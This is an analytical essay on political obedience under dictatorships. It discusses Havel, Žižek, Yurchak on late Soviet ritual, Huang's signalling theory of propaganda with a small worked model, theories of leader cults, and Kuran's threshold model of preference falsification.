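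The greengrocer's behavior involves both kinds of lie, since he pretends partly to keep his holiday in Bulgaria. But Krása finds Havel unclear about how the two are connected. In the 1978 essay, consumerism seems to come first, because people attached to their comforts are easy to push into pretending. In an open letter to President Gustáv Husák three years earlier, Havel had suggested the reverse, that people had retreated into private life and consumption because the invasion of 1968 and its aftermath had destroyed their hope of influencing public affairs.

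Whether the pretence or consumerism is the deeper problem affects what anyone should do about it. A government could end the pretence by abolishing the compulsory rituals, which is an ordinary political reform. If consumerism is the deeper problem, free elections would change much less, and Havel wrote that parliamentary democracy could at best be a transitional solution. Krása asks whether ending the pretence would still have been worth the effort if consumerism survived. He also asks how Havel could know that consumerism had no political remedy, if a political event had helped to cause it.

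Krása also thinks the phrase leaves out too much of people's lives. The greengrocer restocks the onions, helps his children revise for the university entrance exam, and perhaps spends weekends at a country cottage. The regime affects all of this, since a bad political record could keep the children out of university however much they revised, but it doesn't explain why he wants them to go. The more his obedience is explained by wanting to keep the cottage and the university places, the less we need a special theory of ritual, because he would probably have displayed a picture of a tractor for the same reason. Havel's theory is better at explaining how he could display the slogan year after year without feeling ashamed.

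### Žižek on people who see through it

The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek, who grew up in socialist Yugoslavia, would not expect it to make any difference if the greengrocer laughed at the sign while putting it up. In *The Sublime Object of Ideology* (1989), he borrows from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk to argue that many people know very well what they are doing and do it anyway. He therefore rejects the idea that ideology is a set of false beliefs which people would abandon once they saw through them.

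Žižek concludes that ideology lies in what people do, and uses money as an example. Most shoppers would say that a banknote has only the value people agree to give it, but at the till they treat it as though the value were in the paper. The economy depends on this behaviour and would run no better if shoppers also believed the paper itself was valuable. In the same way, the slogans stay up whether the people who hang them are devout, bored or sarcastic.

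Žižek thinks that irony can even help a regime, because someone who laughs at the slogan in private can think of himself as independent and has less reason to take it down. If so, a regime should have more trouble with people who take its claims literally. Žižek applied this idea to Laibach, a Slovenian rock group that performed in a totalitarian style without any sign of irony. He thought this was more disturbing to the authorities than satire.

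The experience of some Soviet dissidents supports his point. In *Socialist in Form, Indeterminate in Content* (2011), the literary scholar Kevin Platt and the historian Benjamin Nathans describe the "legalists", who demanded that the state follow its own laws. Aleksandr Volpin, who began this approach, pointed out in 1964 that no law obliged Soviet citizens to believe in communism. The authorities tolerated many jokes about the constitution but prosecuted people who insisted on the rights listed in it.

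It is harder to show that irony makes people more obedient. A man might laugh because he has to obey, in which case the laughter doesn't keep him obeying, and he may be among the first to stop obeying when it becomes safe. Žižek argues mostly from anecdotes and films. Yurchak, who came across his work in the early 1990s, explains in Andres Kurg's *Interview with Alexei Yurchak* (2014) that he found it inspiring but thought Žižek generalised too quickly. Yurchak wanted to find out what people in one socialist country had actually been doing when they voted, marched and joked.

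### How Soviet official language became fixed

In 1987 Yurchak gave up a scientific career in Leningrad to manage AVIA, a rock band whose performers marched in workers' overalls, shouted slogans and built human pyramids. They did this so cheerfully that audiences couldn't agree whether they were for or against the Soviet system. To gather evidence for his book *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2006, reissued by Princeton in 2026), he advertised in newspapers in eight cities for diaries, letters and other personal writings from the Soviet years. He wanted documents from the time because, he told Kurg, many people who had merely felt distant from the state later remembered themselves as its opponents.

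Yurchak's argument starts from a distinction he adapted from the British philosopher J. L. Austin. A statement has a literal (or "constative") side, which describes something truly or falsely, and a performative side, which does something in the setting where the statement is made. Yurchak gives an example in *Alexei Yurchak: The present moral catastrophe, the USSR, and Putin* (2023), an interview with the broadcaster Radio Svoboda. You don't tell a friend who has been seriously ill that he looks terrible, because you are there to support him and keep up the friendship, not to give a medical description. A vote also has both sides. A woman who raises her hand may be expressing the opinion that a resolution is right, but she is also casting a vote that helps to pass it, whatever her opinion is.

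Yurchak then explains how the literal side of official language lost its importance. Stalin acted as its editor. He could announce that a phrase was correct or mistaken, and everyone else adjusted. After he died in 1953, no successor could judge the language from outside. An official drafting a speech had nobody to tell him whether a new phrase was an improvement or a political error, so the safest course was to use phrases already in print. The next official copied him. Whole blocks of text passed from one speech to another, and particular nouns acquired compulsory adjectives.

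Yurchak calls the result authoritative discourse, the Russian literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin's term for language that others have to quote and refer to but cannot alter. Nobody had to plan it, as with the dreams in M's regiment, but the incentives worked in the opposite direction. The second Syrian soldier outdid the first, whereas a careful Soviet official repeated what the last one had said. Perhaps the incentives differed because Assad was alive and people could compete to please him, while the later Soviet leaders presented themselves as followers of Lenin, who had died decades earlier.

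Once the forms were fixed, repeating them exactly came to matter more than their literal meaning, which could then drift. Yurchak calls this the performative shift. Masha, who sat on a school committee of the Komsomol (the party's youth league) in Kaliningrad in the mid-1980s, became so good at the official style that she often couldn't explain in her own words what she had written. In his 2014 preface to the Russian edition, *Eto bylo navsegda, poka ne konchilos*, Yurchak suggests that Russian courts had come to work in a similar way. In political trials especially, the wording and the courtroom procedure could follow the law precisely while the verdict had little to do with what the law meant.

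### A Komsomol meeting

Suppose thirty young engineers at a Leningrad institute stay after work for a Komsomol meeting. The secretary, who is one of them, reads out a resolution on raising the level of ideological work. A man at the back has a novel open under the desk. The secretary asks who is in favour, thirty hands go up, and he writes "unanimous" in the minutes.

In literal terms, thirty people have endorsed a policy that most of them did not listen to. On Yurchak's reading, the secretary was really asking, roughly, whether they were the kind of people who understood that the ritual had to go on, and they truthfully answered yes. The minutes go to the district committee, which has no reason to investigate the institute. The secretary has kept his friends out of trouble and can turn to things they care about. For example, a Leningrad Komsomol secretary whom Yurchak calls Andrei used his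 position to organize rock concerts.

Suppose a woman at the meeting asks what "raising the level" would involve. Her colleagues would think of her as an "activist", a slightly embarrassing person who takes the content seriously. They would probably also be annoyed with a man who voted against the resolution. One of Yurchak's interviewees disliked a colleague who refused on moral principle to pay his Komsomol dues, because the refusal was "not just silly and useless" but could get other people into trouble. Most people thought of themselves as "normal", meaning neither activists nor dissidents.

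In Havel's account, the greengrocer's workmates also wonder what has got into him. Havel sees people enslaving one another, but from inside Yurchak's meeting the same behaviour looks more like friends sparing one another a wasted evening. Both descriptions could be true of the same thirty engineers, and we can't tell from a show of hands which fits better.

### Living "vnye"

The Russian word *vnye* means "outside". Yurchak uses "living *vnye*" for taking part in the system's institutions and rituals while giving them meanings that the state neither intended nor controlled. People who lived this way still went to work, voted, and accepted the state's housing and education, so they had not dropped out of society. Living *vnye* also differs from acting "as if" in the Syrian sense, because the man with the novel under his desk had no view on whether the resolution was true.

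The band AVIA's finances illustrate this well. From 1987, local Komsomol committees could sponsor bands like theirs. The committee officially organised the tours and reported them to the state as "Komsomol youth work", but the band arranged everything itself, sold its own tickets and T-shirts, and played what it liked. Because the reports followed the required form, the state couldn't see what the band was actually doing. This was during Gorbachev's reforms, when such arrangements became much more common, so it is weaker evidence about the 1970s.

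Yurchak disagrees with Havel most clearly about values. He found that many people who were bored by the meetings still believed in values they regarded as socialist, such as equality, education and concern for the common good. Igor, a provincial Komsomol organiser whose parents were both doctors, despised the league's "tedious formalism" but thought that the government was basically there to provide free hospitals and good schools. Yurchak also read letters from the 1970s by a young man from Yakutsk, in Siberia, who admired Marx, thought that party bosses misunderstood communism, and collected black-market records by King Crimson and Pink Floyd. The young man saw no conflict between these interests and argued that the best Western rock was directly connected to the communist dream.

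It would be odd to say that these men were living within a lie, but they weren't resisting either. Part of the disagreement with Havel may be geographical, since Russians had made their own revolution, while Czechs and Slovaks had Soviet troops stationed among them after 1968. Havel allowed that ideology might still have some influence in Russia, though he put this down to a "serf mentality".

The rest depends on whether a ritual statement asserts anything. Most of the engineers lied if they were stating their opinions when they raised their hands, but not if the gesture was more like ending a letter to the tax office with "yours faithfully". Havel's reading of the greengrocer's sign is fairly close to Yurchak's view. If displaying the sign means "I am obedient", that message is true, and the greengrocer is dishonest only if he uses the excuse about the workers of the world. Someone who no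 longer notices the words has nothing to excuse, so the dishonesty diminishes as the performative shift progresses.

### The argument over Yurchak's book

The historian Sheila Fitzpatrick admired much of Yurchak's book, but in *Normal People* (2006), her review for the *London Review of Books*, she took him to be claiming that the Soviet Union fell because the way people talked changed. She thought nobody would accept that without a strong prior commitment to "the primacy of language". Yurchak replied in a letter to the magazine that he had asked why the collapse was unexpected, not what caused it. He argued that people had built lives within the official forms, and because the official language could not describe those lives, neither they nor foreign scholars could see how much had changed.

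Yurchak was right about the question he had asked, but it is hard to separate from the question of what caused the Soviet collapse. He wrote that he was studying the conditions that made the collapse possible, and as Platt and Nathans point out, that is already part of an explanation of what led to it. An account of those conditions can help explain the collapse without identifying what triggered it.

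Fitzpatrick also doubted that "the system" had enabled as much as Yurchak thought. The state produced short-wave radios in growing numbers while jamming some of the foreign stations that people bought them to hear. To Yurchak this shows that official language permitted interest in the West in some contexts and not in others. Fitzpatrick gives the simpler explanation that Soviet institutions often disagreed or didn't pay attention to one another. She also thought it reasonable to see some resistance in people who gave up professional careers to work as watchmen or street-sweepers so that they had time for their own interests.

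Yurchak's sample is another weakness. Kormina (2015), in *A Review of Alexei Yurchak, Eto bylo navsegda, poka ne konchilos*, notes that he presents the book as the story of a whole generation, but its typical character is a Leningrader with an engineering degree who sees the Komsomol as a way to get ahead. Such a person had more to gain from the rituals than a farm worker did, and more interesting things to do afterwards.

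The most damaging criticism, from Platt and Nathans, is that living vnye took more effort than Yurchak admits. In 1985 a woman told the anthropologist Nancy Ries that Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident, "doesn't exist for us". Yurchak cites this as a sign that dissidents were irrelevant to most people and describes her as speaking with sincerity and passion, but Ries had written that she said it smugly. The state had banished Sakharov to the city of Gorky five years earlier, and a person who insists that he doesn't exist has clearly been thinking about him. One of Yurchak's interviewees remembered feeling "repulsion" as she listened to a dissenting fellow student, a reaction people seldom have to something irrelevant to them.

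Yurchak had partly conceded this by the time he spoke to Kurg. He said that people actively and constantly maintained their distance from politics, and he called the result a kind of politics in its own right. Platt and Nathans had gone further, describing an unwritten bargain in which officials mostly stopped enforcing their claim to regulate private life, and citizens in return behaved "as if" their private conduct had no political meaning. Their main example is Natalia Baranskaya's story *A Week Like Any Other* (1969), whose heroine, Olga, works in a laboratory and has two small children. When a survey on birth rates starts an argument among her colleagues, she jokes that she had her children "purely out of considerations of state". In the original manuscript she also loses her temper at a compulsory political class and demands to be let off it. The magazine's editors cut that passage,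 and Baranskaya restored it when she republished the story in 1989.

If Platt and Nathans are right, educated Russians no longer had to pretend very hard that they believed the slogans, but instead pretended that their reading circles and kitchen conversations had nothing to do with politics. This would also bring them closer to the dissidents than they liked to think. Yurchak treats "living in truth" as a grand heroic story, but Platt and Nathans point out that Havel had small everyday steps in mind, such as not putting a sign in a window. Many Soviet dissidents also wanted to be apolitical.

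### Yurchak on wartime Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, journalists asked Yurchak whether his ideas applied again. In Meduza's *It's impossible for the system not to change* (2022), he argued that most Russians who seemed to support the government did so passively, because they saw it as impossible to remove, and that their support would disappear quickly once removing it seemed possible. He was more interested in the growing number of people who refused to answer pollsters than in those who said they approved. He took this refusal to choose in the state's terms as a sign that living vnye was spreading. A year later he told Radio Svoboda that people said "I am for" to pollsters so that the state would leave them alone, much as they had voted yes at Komsomol meetings.

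He also saw limits to the comparison. Living vnye, as he had described it, presupposed a state with total control, and Russia had until recently had some independent newspapers and legal protests. The propaganda had also changed. Soviet officials promoted one picture of the future, but Russian broadcasters gave several contradictory accounts of the same event so that viewers would conclude that nobody could know the truth and they had better stay out of it. The Soviet state had wanted the engineers at the meeting even if they were reading novels, while for most of Putin's rule the government was content for people like them to stay at home.

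Yurchak expected change to begin at the top, as it had under Gorbachev, and millions of people to be ready for it. He may be right, but refusing to talk to a pollster is weak evidence of readiness, because people also refuse when they are busy or frightened, or don't care. More generally, it is hard to apply a theory about why a collapse was unexpected to a government that hasn't collapsed. If a system of this kind looks permanent until shortly before it ends, we can infer almost nothing from its apparent permanence about how long it has left. Yurchak did give a rough date, telling Meduza that he thought, or wanted to hope, that the Russian system would change completely in less than a decade, which means by 2032.

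## The view that empty propaganda signals strength

Havel's greengrocer and Yurchak's engineers kept the rituals going by taking part in them. But people in dictatorships are also an audience for official ideology, on television and billboards, and much of it is too dull or implausible to persuade anyone. In *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), the political scientist Haifeng Huang argues that such propaganda can still work, because only a strong state has the resources to fill public life with messages that nobody wants. In his account, people who see these messages everywhere conclude that the state is strong and become less willing to challenge it, whatever they think of the messages.

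Economists call this signalling, which means showing a hidden quality by doing something that would be too burdensome for those who lack it. A company that makes reliable washing machines can offer a ten-year guarantee cheaply, but a company that makes bad ones would go bankrupt paying for repairs. A customer can therefore tell from the guarantee which machines are reliable, even if she distrusts the advertising.

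### Xinwen Lianbo and Trajan's Column

Huang's example is *Xinwen Lianbo*, the news programme that China's state broadcaster shows at seven every evening. He calls it "a constant target of mockery among ordinary citizens", in a passage Rob Henderson quotes in *The True Purpose of Propaganda*. The programme probably persuades few of the people who mock it, but they still know that the government can put it in front of the whole country every night and that nobody has managed to stop it.

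Huang thinks that propaganda "may sometimes need to be dull and unpersuasive" so that people recognise it as propaganda. If the government showed a gripping spy drama at seven instead, a large audience would prove only that people enjoy spy dramas. Wedeen's argument about the "premier pharmacist" works the same way.

The dullness may also have a more ordinary cause. In a later article, *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), Huang distinguishes crude, heavy-handed "hard propaganda" from subtler, sleeker "soft propaganda", and suggests that junior officials used to old-fashioned methods find the hard kind easier to produce. Viewers could draw the same conclusion about the state's strength whatever the cause, because that conclusion depends on how hard it would be to impose the programme on a whole country, however easy it was to write.

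The political scientist Xavier Márquez discussed Huang's article in a post of the same name on his blog, Abandoned Footnotes (2015), and compared it with the French historian Paul Veyne's account of Trajan's Column in Rome. A frieze of 184 scenes and about a thousand figures spirals up the thirty-metre shaft, but nobody on the ground can make out more than the first two turns. Veyne therefore doubted that Romans learned much from it about Trajan's conquest of Dacia, but they could see that Trajan was able to put up an enormous column with far more carving than anyone needed. Márquez adds that most people pay too little attention to official symbols to take in their meaning, let alone disbelieve it. A passer-by who never wonders what the frieze shows can still be impressed by the size of the column.

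### A small model

A simple model shows why only strong regimes might run such campaigns, and why a campaign could deter someone who hates it. The numbers are made up for illustration.

Suppose a regime is either strong or weak, and citizens can't tell which. A propaganda campaign costs a strong regime 2, because it already controls the broadcasters and has a party branch in every workplace. A weak regime would have to buy off editors and guard its billboards, so the campaign would cost it 6. Either kind of regime gains 4 if citizens think it is strong and nothing if they think it is weak.

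If citizens treat a campaign as proof of strength, a strong regime gains by campaigning, since 4 − 2 = 2, and a weak regime loses, since 4 − 6 = −2. So only the strong regime campaigns, and citizens are right to treat the campaign as proof. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, because the two types of regime behave differently and an observer can tell them apart. The reasoning holds even if nobody believes the campaign's message.

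Now take a citizen who is deciding whether to protest. She gains 10 if the protest succeeds, loses 4 if it fails, and gets 0 if she stays at home. The chance of success is 0.1 against a strong regime and 0.5 against a weak one. At first she thinks the regime is equally likely to be strong or weak, so she puts the chance of success at 0.3, halfway between the two. Protesting is then just worthwhile:

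0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 4 = 0.2

After the campaign, she knows that the regime is strong, and protesting is a bad bet:

0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 4 = −2.6

Without a campaign, she would have concluded that the regime was weak, and protesting would have been worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3. A strong regime that stopped campaigning would therefore look weak. This may be one reason governments keep programmes like *Xinwen Lianbo* on the air long after audiences have started mocking them.

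The campaign may also make her angry and more eager to see the regime gone. If this raises the value of a successful protest from 10 to 12, protesting is still worth only 0.1 × 12 − 0.9 × 4 = −2.4, so she stays at home. She would protest only if success were worth more than 36 to her. A campaign can therefore make a government both less popular and safer, as Huang's 2018 article reports from an experiment.

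This result depends on the campaign being convincing. If it raises her estimate of the probability that the regime is strong only from 50 to 60 per cent, she puts the chance of success at 0.26. Protesting is then worth −0.36 if the campaign hasn't angered her, and she stays at home. If it has angered her enough that she values success at 12, protesting is worth 0.16 and the campaign fails to deter her.

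The weakest assumption is probably that both regimes gain equally from looking strong. A weak regime has more to fear from protest, so it should be willing to spend more to prevent it. If looking strong were worth 7 to a weak regime, it would spend the 6 and campaign too. Citizens would then see a campaign in either case and learn nothing from it. So the theory works only if a campaign requires something that a weak regime can't buy even when its survival depends on it, such as the cooperation of thousands of local officials. The model also fixes a protest's chance of success in advance, although in reality it depends on how many people turn up.

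### Huang's survey of students

Huang tested his theory on students at a Chinese university, all of whom had to take courses in ideological and political education. Hardly anyone liked these courses. Abandoned Footnotes reports that only 8.0 per cent of those he surveyed said they studied for them even somewhat actively. The rest half-listened, ignored the lectures, crammed before the exam or skipped some classes.

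Since every student had to take the courses, Huang could not compare students who had taken them with students who hadn't. Instead, he measured exposure by how much of the content each student could recall. He then compared recall with students' answers about how satisfied they were with China's system of government, how strong they thought the state was at maintaining social control, and how willing they were to take part in political dissent. He adjusted for academic standing, family income, Communist Party membership and other factors.

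Huang found that students with more exposure to the courses were no more satisfied with the system of government than other students. But they were more likely to believe that the state was strong in maintaining social control, and they were less willing to dissent. If the courses had worked by persuasion, these students should have liked the government more. The results fit the signalling theory well, but several other explanations are possible.

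A cautious student might learn the official answers and also stay away from protests, because she wants to avoid trouble. Adjusting for grades wouldn't remove this difference, since bold students can get good grades too. A student who already thinks the state is strong, and hopes to work for it, has an extra reason to learn the material. Márquez wondered whether the better students might be better at judging how strong the government is. A reply under his post, signed "HF", quotes Huang's article as saying that students of similar academic standing still varied in how much attention they had paid, partly for random reasons. This answers the objection about ability fairly well, but it doesn't rule out caution or ambition as explanations.

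Recall is also an odd measure for this theory. If propaganda works through the act of imposing it, a student who reads a novel throughout the lecture should get the signal too. She can see a hall full of people who would rather be elsewhere, and she knows that the university made them come. She may even be more impressed by the state's power than a student who finds the lecture interesting. Recall makes more sense as a rough measure of attendance, since students who skipped classes would remember less and also have seen less of the captive audience.

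The finding about satisfaction is also open to interpretation, because an average of no change could mean that the lectures left everyone's opinion alone, or that they won over some students and irritated others. People in their twenties at one university also can't represent a country of over a billion. Huang acknowledged in his 2018 article that earlier evidence for the theory was mostly qualitative or observational, and that the results may be biased because nobody had assigned the propaganda at random.

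### Constrained and unconstrained rulers

If hard propaganda is a signal that only powerful rulers can send, weaker rulers should produce something else. Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter looked for such a pattern in *Propaganda in Autocracies* (2023), using more than eight million articles from state-run newspapers in 59 countries. They argue that the kind of propaganda a ruler produces depends on whether elections meaningfully constrain him. Rulers without that constraint publish absurd praise to show that they can repress and dominate people. Those who are constrained need to persuade voters, so their newspapers are more neutral and sometimes admit bad news.

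According to Huang's 2024 review of their book, the Carters found that propaganda under unconstrained rulers was about four times as favourable to the regime as Fox News is to the Republican Party. They also expected constrained and unconstrained governments to differ less in their coverage of foreign countries, and found some evidence for this. A claim can demonstrate power through its absurdity only if people recognise it as absurd. A reader in Damascus knows that the president isn't the country's best pharmacist, but may not know whether a story about unemployment in Belgium is absurd. Huang admires this point but suggests another reason for the similarity. Both kinds of government have small budgets for foreign reporting and copy from the same international news agencies.

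Huang accepts that propaganda varies with the constraints on a ruler but doubts that the constraints cause the variation. In Gabon in the 1990s, students protested, workers went on strike and France put pressure on President Bongo. He agreed to term limits and legalised independent newspapers, and the state media became less fawning. The Carters use Gabon to show that propaganda can change while the same man remains in office. Huang replies that Bongo had lost power relative to the rest of society, which would explain both why he made the concessions and why the state media could no longer praise him so absurdly.

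If Huang is right, absurd praise on a front page is a fairly reliable sign that a ruler is powerful, because a ruler who was losing power would have had to tone it down. If the lack of real elections is enough to produce absurd praise, a ruler with an unreliable army could publish it too, and his citizens would be wrong to be frightened by it. The Carters' data seem to fit both explanations.

The Carters also found that more favourable coverage of a regime went with fewer protests the next day, a delay so short that it surprised Huang a little. They argue that articles in China's *Workers' Daily* on the anniversaries of separatist movements in Tibet and Xinjiang reduced protests in the eastern provinces. Most people there don't know the dates, so the articles are unlikely to have coincided with a local reason to protest. Huang finds the design clever but points out that few people in China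 now read the *Workers' Daily*, and that its posts on the social network Weibo often get no comments. This is a serious problem for a signalling explanation, because people have to see propaganda for it to signal strength. Anyone standing in front of Trajan's Column sees it, even though most of it can't be read, but people who don't open a newspaper don't see the articles inside.

### Praise as a test for officials

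*Cults of personality, preference falsification, and the dictator's dilemma* (Crabtree, Kern and Siegel, 2020) is about what a dictator learns about his subordinates, rather than what the public learns about the state, which interests Huang and the Carters. Frightened people lie about their loyalty, so he can't find out who is useful by asking them. He can instead set them a task that some people find harder than others, a method economists call screening.

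Suppose a president's aides expect three deputy ministers to toast him at dinner as the greatest living poet. The first loves the president and half believes it. The second doesn't believe it but will say whatever gets him promoted. The third can't bring himself to say it and toasts the president's health instead. In the model, such praise is psychologically hard to give because it requires people to falsify their preferences. It is easier for the loyal and the unscrupulous, so the president learns from the toasts to pass over the third man.

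The dictator still can't tell his admirers from opportunists, who will praise him just as loudly if the rewards are large enough. Márquez explains in *Unscrupulous Flattery* (2020), on Abandoned Footnotes, that he once thought this problem was fatal to the idea that cults reveal loyalty. Crabtree and colleagues answer that a dictator has jobs for both kinds of men, and may want a loyal one to run the newspapers and an unscrupulous one to run the prisons. Their epigraph, a line doubtfully attributed to Napoleon, is "the man who will say anything will do anything." Their model works best when each kind of man wants the job the dictator would choose for him, since the men's own choices then help to sort them.

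The test also becomes less useful with repetition. Once every deputy minister has called the president a great poet, nobody learns anything from hearing it again, so the praise has to become more extreme. Márquez calls this flattery inflation, and the dreams in M's regiment may be an example of it. A dictator who enjoys the toasts is also in danger, because he will start to reward men for pleasing him instead of using their toasts to judge them.

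Crabtree and colleagues restrict their argument to elites. A shopkeeper in Aleppo would not have been made a minister for hanging up Assad's portrait, and Assad would never have known whether it was up. The model therefore can't explain why ordinary people had to take part. It doesn't explain statues either. Saparmurat Niyazov's government in Turkmenistan spent millions on monuments to him, and Márquez points out that Niyazov was hardly the main audience for them.

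Márquez doubts that the model explains even Stalin's inner circle very well. By the 1930s Stalin had watched these men crush uprisings and arrest supposed saboteurs, so he didn't need flattery to find out whether they were ruthless. Lazar Kaganovich, who coined the word "Stalinism", seems to have been truly in awe of him and survived. But Lavrentiy Beria, who in Márquez's view would have betrayed anyone for an advantage, ended up in charge of the secret police. In China, Lin Biao, a main promoter of the cult of Mao, seems to have had no illusions about him. Márquez thinks the praise mainly made it harder for rivals to combine against the leader, since each of them had publicly declared him superior. If so, the cult worked on the politburo much as Huang thinks propaganda works on the public.

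### Praise from below

In the signalling model, a regime decides whether to pay for a campaign, but plenty of praise for Soviet leaders came from people who wanted something from them. Abandoned Footnotes describes the historian Malte Rolf's research on the 1930s, when towns and institutions competed to attach themselves to members of the Moscow leadership. A medical institute tried to name itself after Vyacheslav Molotov as part of a bid for the right to award doctorates. A university tried to take Kaganovich's name partly to get money for a new dormitory. In Voronezh, a party committee that was in danger during the Terror begged Kaganovich to attend a festival in his honour.

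If a local committee planned a bust of Lenin, the committee above it needed a bigger one. Soon almost every institution carried some leader's name, so a name no longer set an institution apart, but it was nearly impossible to go without one. The merchants who put up hospitality tents in Damascus in 1991 may have been in the same position.

Praise from below weakens the idea that a regime proves its strength by wasting its own money. But the choice of name can still show observers whom local officials expect to stay in power, because a university hoping for a dormitory has to pick a patron who will be around long enough to pay for it. Local officials often guessed wrong. Many of the leaders whom towns honoured in the early 1930s fell in the Terror, and the towns had to change the street signs again.

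### Where the signalling view departs from Wedeen's

Huang and Wedeen agree that propaganda can produce obedience without persuading anyone, and that its emptiness can help. Huang has a clearer answer to Wedeen's question of why a poor government would spend money on claims that few people believed, because he thinks part of the point is that a weaker government couldn't have done it. But he mainly describes what an audience learns, while she mainly describes what happens to people who perform. In *Two Models of Political Leader Cults* (2018), Márquez makes a related distinction between treating a cult as propaganda that shows the leader in a good light and treating it as a ritual of worship.

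Suppose two sisters live in Damascus in 1991. One marches for Assad every few months, and the other has a medical exemption and watches the marches on television. If Huang is right, the rallies should deter them about equally, since both can see that the regime can fill the streets. If Wedeen is right, the sister who marches should be more obedient, because she has practiced obeying and helped put on the display.

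The two views also differ about a regime whose strength nobody doubts. After Hama, few Syrians can have needed posters to know that Assad was dangerous. If citizens are already certain that a government is strong, another signal can't change their minds, and the money spent on it is wasted. Wedeen would still expect the rituals to matter, as drill matters to soldiers who already know who is in command. A defender of the signalling view could reply that strength changes. Assad's heart attack in 1983 gave Syrians good reason to wonder how strong he still was. A nightly broadcast or a yearly march at least shows that the government can still organise one.

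Huang's and Wedeen's predictions differ most when a government visibly weakens. On Huang's account, people obeyed because they inferred that the government was strong, so they should change their behaviour as soon as they learn otherwise, perhaps within days. On Wedeen's, years of performance trained them to obey, so they should take longer to change. The Syrians who still whispered months after leaving the country fit Wedeen's prediction better, if they did so from habit rather than fear.

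## The view that people obey because they cannot count on others

In Huang's account, a citizen's decision to protest depends on how strong she thinks the government is, but in Timur Kuran's it depends mostly on how many other people she expects to join her. Even a weak government can arrest one person, so if she expects to be alone she will stay at home. Kuran set out this theory in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), applied it to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991) and extended it in his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He wanted to explain why revolutions surprise even the people working for them. The Shah of Iran, for example, left the country in January 1979. The previous spring, Ayatollah Khomeini had been telling the public that the Shah was about to fall but telling his close associates that the Shah would survive.

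### Conviction and the cost of standing out

In Kuran's model, a person choosing which side to support in public cares about how others will treat her and about her own integrity, because it is unpleasant to support in public what she rejects in private. Supporters of a side reward one another with company, protection and a sense of importance, so the side becomes more attractive as it grows.

The citizen in Kuran's model ignores the benefits of a change of government because her own support makes almost no difference to whether it happens. The economist Gordon Tullock had already left these benefits out of his theory of revolution, in which people simply join the side that treats them better. Kuran added integrity, which helps explain why some of the Shah's supporters held out at great risk even after he had gone. They had preferred him most strongly, so they would have found it hardest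 to pretend otherwise.

Some made-up numbers show how this produces a tipping point. Let S be the share of people she expects to support the opposition openly, and let x be her private preference, from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely for the opposition). Suppose that supporting the opposition is worth 10S + 4x to her, and supporting the government is worth 10(1 − S) + 4(1 − x). She joins the opposition when

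10S + 4x > 10(1 − S) + 4(1 − x), which simplifies to S > 0.7 − 0.4x.

If she is entirely for the opposition, she joins once she expects more than 30 per cent of people to support it openly. If she is entirely for the government, she still changes sides at 70 per cent, and from then on she is falsifying her preference by publicly supporting the opposition. Now suppose integrity matters three times as much to her, so that both 4s become 12s. If she is entirely for the opposition, she will protest even if she expects nobody else to.

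Kuran defines a person's threshold as the share of the population that must already be in open opposition before she joins. Two people with the same opinion of the president can have very different thresholds if one has a government job and the other has nothing to lose.

### Ten people and one small change

Kuran's example is a society of ten people, each of whom makes up 10 per cent of the population.

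| | Thresholds (per cent) | Number who protest |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 1 |
| Second person's threshold falls to 10 | 0, **10**, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 9 |
| Fourth person's threshold falls to 20 instead | 0, 20, 20, **20**, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 1 |

At first, the person with a threshold of 0 protests whatever anyone else does. That puts 10 per cent of the population in open opposition, but everyone else needs at least 20 per cent before protesting, so no one else joins.

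Suppose the police then insult the second person's brother, and her threshold falls from 20 to 10, so one protester is now enough for her to join. When she does, opposition reaches 20 per cent, which brings in the third person, and the resulting 30 per cent brings in the fourth. This continues until nine people are protesting. The tenth never joins, because his threshold is 100 and opposition cannot reach 100 per cent without him.

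If the police insult the fourth person's brother instead, his threshold falls from 30 to 20. He now needs two people to be protesting, but there is still only one, so he stays at home.

Either insult lowers the average threshold from 47 to 46, so a pollster who could measure thresholds would report the same slight increase in willingness to protest. But nobody can measure them, and the second person may not know her own until she joins. The government, the protester and the other nine could therefore all be astonished by what happens, though afterwards any of them could explain it by pointing to how much people had hated the police. Kuran writes that "there is no actor named 'the crowd' or 'the opposition'" (quoted in Gimelstein's 2013 summary of the article).

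The example is so dramatic partly because the thresholds are evenly spaced. If the thresholds of the fourth person and everyone after him had been at least 60 per cent, the insult to the second person's brother would have led to only three protesters. So the theory shows that a quiet country may be one small event away from an uprising, but it does not show that any particular country is. It is also hard to test, because high thresholds can always explain why nothing happened.

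### How a ritual raises thresholds

A compulsory march hides opposition. The second person, whose threshold is now 10, joins only if she knows about the first protester. If he is shouting in a square full of people chanting for the president, and the evening news shows only the chanting, she will think that nobody is protesting and stay quiet.

The march also makes abstention visible, like the empty seat in the stadium. This makes standing out riskier, which raises people's thresholds. If all ten thresholds rise by ten points, even the first person waits for others to protest, and nobody does.

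Calling a march can leave the government worse off. Once staying at home counts as opposition, a half-empty square shows everyone how many people stayed at home, and nobody could count them before the march.

### Unknown opinions and unknown actions

Gimelstein lists three reasons Kuran gives for Eastern Europeans' obedience: the state punished its opponents, people had to support it in public, and they did not know how many others shared their dislike of it. Social psychologists call this last situation pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately reject something but wrongly think most others accept it. Sunstein (2025), in *Preference Falsification*, quotes a former Nazi who was asked about opposition under Hitler and replied, "How would anybody know what somebody else opposes or doesn't oppose?"

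People in Wedeen's Syria can't have obeyed only because each thought he was alone in his disbelief. They generally knew that others were pretending too, and had laughed together at the president's titles for years. If thinking they were alone had been all that sustained the cult, the jokes should have ended it.

Kuran's theory can survive this objection because a potential protester, like the soldiers in M's regiment, needs to know what other people will do, which she can't reliably predict from their opinions. She might know that all nine others despise the president without knowing that one has a sick child, another wants a promotion and a third is braver than he looks.

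Even knowing everyone's threshold would not be enough to predict an uprising. With the original ten thresholds, one protester is a stable outcome, since nobody else wants to join him, but nine protesters would be stable too. If the first nine people all turned up on the same morning, each would see eight others, or 80 per cent of the population, and none of them needs more than that. So the same ten people, with the same opinions and thresholds, could have either a lone protester or an uprising, depending on what they expect of one another. In *COU 4*, an online university lesson on Kuran's model, each person decides whether to protest based on how many others she expects to take part.

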